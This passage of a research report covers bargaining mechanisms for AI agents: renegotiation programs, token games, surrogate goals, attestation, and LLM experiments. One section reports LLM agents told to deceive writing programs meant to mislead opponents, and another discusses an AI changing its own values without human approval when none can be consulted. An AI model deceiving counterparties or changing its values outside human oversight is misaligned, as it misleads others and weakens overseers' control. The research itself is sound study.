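Payments also make it harder to agree on an SPI. When one player got their favourite SPI in a game with something to bargain over, the other received on average 15% of their own largest possible gain in plain token games and 9% with payments. The figure was 46% for changed goals without payments, but real bargaining problems were much rarer there.

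If the players can also rule out actions that are worse than some randomized mixture of others, the share of games with an SPI rises from 9.0% to 13.5% for plain token games and from 46.3% to 51.6% with payments.

Random games are a rough guide to real conflicts. The methods without payments nearly always need some dominated actions, and larger random games have few of them. Real disputes may have more, since armed countries often have peaceful options that neither dares to use alone. But the authors measure gains as if all remaining outcomes were equally likely and both players knew this.

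### How these methods compare with renegotiation

Each construction replaces one demanding requirement of renegotiation with another.

| | What players must be able to check | What they must believe | What they can improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Renegotiation programs** | The other player's whole program, before play | The other side won't respond worse to a program that renegotiates | Any inefficient outcome, if both programs accept the same replacement |
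| **Changed goals** | That each representative follows its new goals | Representatives play games with the same structure in the same way | Games that contain a better copy of the part in play |
| **Token games** | The tokens and the actions that follow | They will play the token game as they would have played the original | All outcomes together, along one line for each player |
| **Token games with an outside bet** | The payments as well | The same, and that the sale doesn't affect play | Almost any game with an inefficient outcome, by the price of the bet |

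Renegotiation can improve more outcomes than a plain token game can. In these experiments, a random game without dominated actions has at least nine outcomes, which would rarely all be efficient. A renegotiation function would therefore exist for nearly every such game, while a plain token game would almost never help.

But renegotiation also changes the incentives. In the dispute over the sea route, suppose both countries' programs replace a naval war with joint control, worth 2 to each. Sending the navy is now the better default whatever the other country does. It earns 5 instead of 2 if the other country makes an announcement, and 2 instead of 0 if the other country sends its navy. Both countries therefore choose the navy as their default and get 2, which is worse for a country that would otherwise have got 5.

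If the countries would otherwise have played the symmetric equilibrium, each would have expected about 1.5. The token game raises this to 2.9, which is better than 2. But if the programs replace the war with a lottery worth 3.5 to each country, renegotiation does better than the token game, and the countries never fight. How much renegotiation can gain depends on which replacement the programs agree on and what the players would otherwise have done. The token game's gain is smaller, but it doesn't depend on the players ignoring the safety net when they choose their strategies.

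If each side's cost is 10, none of these methods can replace the war at the start of this section with a peaceful division. The countries together expect 110 units from fighting, but a lottery, payment or token can divide at most 100. The methods deal with disagreement about how people will play, but each player must still consider the replacement at least as good as the outcome it replaces.

### When one player knows more

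Two countries may disagree about the odds because they interpret the same evidence differently, in which case exchanging information won't help. They may also disagree because one knows something the other doesn't.

Suppose the war costs each side 10, and A has a secret weapon that gives it a 70% chance of winning. B doesn't know about the weapon and puts its own chance at 60%, so the countries fight. A expects 60 from the war. B expects 50, but its true expected payoff is 20. If A could prove that it has the weapon, B would lower its estimate to 30%. The two could then hold a lottery that gives A a 70% chance of winning, and each would be 10 better off on average than with the war.

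A may still prefer to keep the secret, because B could use the information to prepare. If preparation cut A's chance of winning to 50%, both countries would expect 40 from the war. B would then refuse a lottery worth only 30, and A would have lost 20 by revealing the secret.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose programs that disclose private information conditionally. In this example, A's program could reveal the weapon only if B's program was certain to accept the 70/30 lottery on seeing the proof, and not to use the proof for anything else. A would then get 70 instead of 60, and B would get 30 instead of 20. The information has to be verifiable, since a country without the weapon would gain by claiming to have one.

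The results on renegotiation don't extend to this case as they stand, because DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that both players know all the payoffs. We could try to drop this assumption by having each program list only the outcomes that its own player prefers to the default. Any outcome on both lists would then be an improvement by each player's own estimate. But the lists would reveal information about those estimates. If A accepts any lottery that gives it at least a 60% chance of winning, and B knows that war would lower A's payoff by 10, B can infer that A puts its chance of winning the war at 70%. In a program game, B can also read A's source code, so A can't hide the estimate inside the program.

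The minimum payoff is even harder to secure, because a program can't compute the Pareto meet projection without knowing the other player's payoff from the original outcome.

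## What has been built and tested with AI agents

No published work appears to implement or simulate renegotiation programs. The closest experiment tests surrogate goals, a different kind of safe Pareto improvement (SPI), in agents that run on language models. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* and write that they know of no earlier experimental work in this area. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested token games on randomly generated payoff tables, but no agents played them.

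There is more evidence on the individual things renegotiation requires. Each side has to verify what the other has committed to and recognize it as a renegotiation program. The programs also have to calculate the default outcome without playing it and know what every outcome is worth to both players.

### Proving which program is running

In a program game, each program reads the other's exact source code. A language-model agent consists mostly of billions of numerical weights, plus a prompt and some ordinary code. Even if its owner publishes all of this, the other side needs evidence that the agent is running the published version.

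Remote attestation can supply some of that evidence. A protected area of a processor measures the software loaded into it and signs a statement of the result. In the Omega system, described in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), the statement covers the agent's code, its language models, any adapters that modify those models, and the user's inputs. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of such systems, an agent can attach the signed statement to its messages so that other agents can check its full configuration before working with it. The statement shows which program is running, but someone still has to work out how that program will behave.

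*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a system that more closely resembles a renegotiation program. A public wrapper surrounds a private agent, and the hardware certifies that a given response passed through the wrapper, without revealing the agent. A renegotiation program also puts a fixed public routine around a default that varies from player to player. But its routine has to run both players' defaults on each other, so the private defaults would have to run together in an environment that both players trust. The certificate also covers only a response that the agent has already given. A commitment also requires that the owner can't replace the program before it acts.

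Many agents send requests to a model hosted by another company. *VET Your Agent* (2025) considers secure hardware, cryptographic proofs of computation and repeated execution by several parties, and finds none of them sufficient for such agents. Secure hardware suits agents that run open models locally, but using it for a hosted model would require the provider to change its systems, which is usually infeasible for a large service.

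### Recognizing a renegotiation program

If both players fill in the same published template, ordinary software can compare the texts. Recognition is harder if the players write their programs differently. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, point out that no general method can formally verify how an arbitrary program behaves, and that trivial changes in the text can defeat exact checks. They propose using language models as approximate interpreters. In their method, agents write strategies as source code, and a language model reads an opponent's code and writes a response.

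In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models can predict a program's behavior from its code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly for 88% of the programs when the class names were hidden, and for 84.2% when every name was replaced with a random string. Models did worse on programs that act randomly. Reasoning step by step improved accuracy a lot. For one small model, it raised accuracy on the original code from 40.2% to 79.7%.

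An accuracy of 88% would be low for renegotiation. Suppose both players in the Scheduling Game use the slot 3 function and their defaults clash. If each program independently recognized the other 88% of the time, both would do so only about 77% of the time, and otherwise the players would miss each other. Recognizing a template may well be easier than predicting ten rounds of play, and current models are much stronger than those of 2025, but nobody seems to have measured how accurately they recognize templates.

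Formal proof avoids such errors for programs that are simple enough. Duclaux and colleagues study DupocBot, which cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a length limit, that the other program will cooperate with it. With a large enough limit, two copies cooperate, although each seems to be waiting for the other. Duclaux and colleagues use Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify how DupocBot and similar programs respond to each other. Such a proof is about the other program's behaviour, so it doesn't depend on matching text. But these programs are short and formally specified, unlike a language model's weights.

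### What happens when models write the programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game against each other. In the Coin Game, players collect coins on a grid, and each can hurt the other by taking coins of the other's colour. The agents rewrote their programs over ten rounds, and before each rewrite they could read the opponent's previous program.

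The programs relied on reading the opponent's code most in the first round, and much less after that. The agents still paid attention to the code, since another language model judged that only 9.9% of the later programs had no link to the opponent's previous one. But they increasingly read it between rounds and then wrote programs that reacted to the opponent's moves. Players who meet only once can't do this, so their renegotiation programs have to analyse the opponent's program themselves.

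Some of the agents had instructions to deceive when it helped them. They sometimes wrote programs that seemed designed to mislead a reader, though they didn't earn substantially more than their opponents. Such programs are still a reason to prefer a strict template over a language model's judgement of what a program will do.

None of this work shows how models handle incompatible demands. The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game mainly test whether players will cooperate, and so do the four games in *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of mechanisms for sustaining cooperation. Lin and colleagues did test coordination games, but their method improves each program against a fixed program that the agent can already read. The Scheduling Game is difficult because both players must submit their programs before seeing each other's.

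### Computing the default and knowing the payoffs

An easy way to find out what a language model would do, without carrying out the action, is to describe the situation to a copy. But the copy's answer can change from one run to the next. If each side runs the defaults separately, one program may calculate that they clash and the other that they coordinate, and the programs will then play parts of different outcomes.

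DiGiovanni and colleagues prove their results only for deterministic programs and say that extending them to random programs is straightforward. In practice, the two sides would need to use the same random numbers or have someone run the defaults once for both. In DiGiovanni's example, two agents bargaining over a successor's values submit their programs to a central server, which could run the defaults if both agents trusted it. The copy of the model must also answer as it would if its answer were final, because a model that knows a clash will do little harm may demand more.

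The requirement that both players know all the payoffs is probably the furthest from real bargaining. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), 216 people, language-model agents, and specialized statistical agents traded coloured chips whose value to each player was private. The paper cites a 1983 result by Myerson and Satterthwaite that under such conditions no bargaining procedure can both be efficient and prevent players from gaining by lying. Renegotiation programs that relied on reported payoffs would face the same problem. For example, Player 1 in the Scheduling Game could claim that not meeting is worth 2, so that only meeting in slot 1 would count as an improvement.

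Agents can also commit through a contract that an outside authority enforces, without reading each other's code. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), language models negotiated contracts that ranged from formal to natural language. The models performed poorly in asymmetric settings, where a fair deal may be less obvious.

### How a surrogate goal works

Suppose Bob lets an AI agent run part of his business. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless the agent withdraws from the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob's business suffers.

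Bob can give his agent the extra goal of preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money, and make it care about this exactly as much as it cares about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success and the same cost if she fails. But if the agent refuses, Bob loses nothing. Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goal" in a 2017 blog post.

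Alice has to believe that the agent has this goal. Even then, she is indifferent between the two threats and may still choose the advertisements. DiGiovanni's agenda addresses this with a cost ratio $\alpha$. The agent is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible ordinary threat that would cost Alice $\alpha$ times as much to carry out. With $\alpha = 1.1$, threatening to burn $100 works as well as threatening to spend $110 on advertisements, so Alice prefers to make the surrogate threat.

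The surrogate should also be unrelated to what Bob really cares about. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of an agent whose surrogate goal is to prevent murder. A death threat would then target both the surrogate goal and the agent's own survival. Even with unrelated goals, a threatener might threaten both to make the threat as large as possible.

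### Four ways to give a model a surrogate goal

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat. They compared four methods:

- **A simple prompt** explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning** trains the model to respond to a surrogate threat as it would to the matching ordinary threat.
- **A three-step method** asks the model to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into an ordinary one, and respond to the translation. Each step takes place in a separate conversation.
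- **A variant of the three-step method** uses a model fine-tuned for the translation.

In the three-step method, the model that makes the decision never sees the surrogate threat or the explanation of surrogate goals. If the first two steps worked perfectly, its response would follow the same pattern as its response to an ordinary threat. The method, like a renegotiation program, leaves the default decision-maker unchanged.

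The tests used 101 scenarios, which the researchers generated with GPT-4 and checked by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spread damaging rumours, at some cost to itself, or to burn the same amount of money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as to spend the money baking pineapple pizzas.

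For each scenario $s$, let $p_s$ be the probability that the unmodified model gives in to the ordinary threat, and $p_s'$ the probability that the modified model gives in to the surrogate threat. The main measure was the average of $(p_s' - p_s)^2$ over the scenarios. Squaring prevents errors in opposite directions from cancelling out. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about 3 percentage points. The researchers estimated these probabilities from 20 responses per scenario.

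At first, some models never gave in to any threat, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Before the test, the researchers adjusted the prompts to make the responses more varied and to discourage giving in to pointless threats. The "default behaviour" in the experiment is therefore partly a result of these adjustments.

### How well the methods worked

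Fine-tuning came closest to matching the responses to ordinary threats, followed closely by the three-step method. The simple prompt did much worse. It is uncertain whether fine-tuning is better than the three-step method, because the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and that model refused to translate so many threats that the three-step method produced usable responses for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

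A surrogate goal should change only how an agent responds to surrogate threats. To check this, the researchers wrote 1,216 scenarios in which a model could prevent money from burning and nobody was making a threat. An agent that took the new goal too seriously might, for example, campaign against an art installation that burns banknotes. The table gives the approximate change in how often the models acted to save the money.

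| Method | Change in behaviour when there is no threat |
|---|---|
| Three-step method | At most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with step-by-step reasoning | Slightly over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without step-by-step reasoning | More than 10 points |

Fine-tuning and the three-step method barely changed how models responded to ordinary threats, and had little or no effect on their scores in tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus much worse on some of these tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, but didn't lower GPT-4's scores. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method because it has the fewest side effects.

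These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures may be a poor guide to current models. The task was also narrow, since the model could only give in or refuse, and every surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary counterpart. A real business might respond to hostile advertisements with its own, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

The threats were also fixed text, so no second agent had to verify the surrogate goal or choose which threat to make. The experiment shows that a model can respond to two kinds of threat in nearly the same way, but it does not show that a surrogate goal would deflect a real opponent's threats.

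This experiment tests renegotiation even less directly, since renegotiation doesn't require changing an agent's goals, and it includes none of the steps that two renegotiation programs go through. Its most relevant finding is that separate code around a model preserved the model's usual bargaining behaviour better than prompt instructions did.

### Commitments that could rule out an SPI

DiGiovanni's agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk proposes tests of whether current models would mistakenly make renegotiation and other SPIs impossible. Some would test behaviour, such as whether a model recommends an irreversible commitment that is incompatible with SPIs, including when a user asks for one. Others would test reasoning by checking whether a model can tell what counts as an SPI, whether it is overconfident about disputed questions, and whether it looks for relevant information before a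 high-stakes commitment. The tests would start with conversations, then move to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents, and then to more realistic simulated environments.

The agenda also proposes simple remedies, such as giving models good material about SPIs in their prompts, which AI companies could also add to training data. A separate benchmark would measure how well models can do research on SPIs, such as finding and fixing errors in theoretical claims. DiGiovanni's informal impression is that models have so far been mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of context.

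A rule that developers adopt for good reasons could also prevent an SPI. In DiGiovanni's example, developers forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a conflict left no humans to ask, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult humans, and expects this to add little risk. That seems optimistic, because the AI would have to judge whether the exception applied.

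This rule wouldn't prevent renegotiation, but a commitment to carry out a threat whatever the other side offers would, as would a ban on running the other side's code.

DiGiovanni acknowledges that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and that results from current models may not apply to later ones. Training meant to prevent these failures could also cause harm elsewhere, which is one reason the agenda targets narrow mistakes rather than how models bargain in general.

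### Smart contracts and climate laws

DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest two other settings where conditional commitments might be practical. One is smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that can make transactions conditional on what other contracts commit to. Their code can be public, and the network checks that it runs as written. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) surveys projects that use blockchains to verify what AI agents do and to keep shared records of it. *VET Your Agent* finds this approach promising for agents that run entirely on a blockchain, but generally unsuitable for those that rely on a hosted language model. Both sides would also have to hide their code until they have committed to it. Otherwise they would be committing in sequence, and the second side could read the first's code before choosing its own.

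The other setting is climate policy. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023) argues that the Paris Agreement has been ineffective partly because most countries' pledges don't depend on what others do, which lets large polluters free-ride. Under the proposed mechanism, each country passes a law stating what it will do if others do certain things. The law then binds the country to the largest set of actions compatible with every country's conditions.

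Suppose one country's law matches the other's emission cuts up to 20 units, and the other's law does the same up to 15. The largest cuts that satisfy both laws are 15 each. This is similar to picking an outcome from the overlap of two renegotiation sets, but without first calculating a default outcome. Legislators can also repeal a law, whereas players in a program game can't withdraw their programs.
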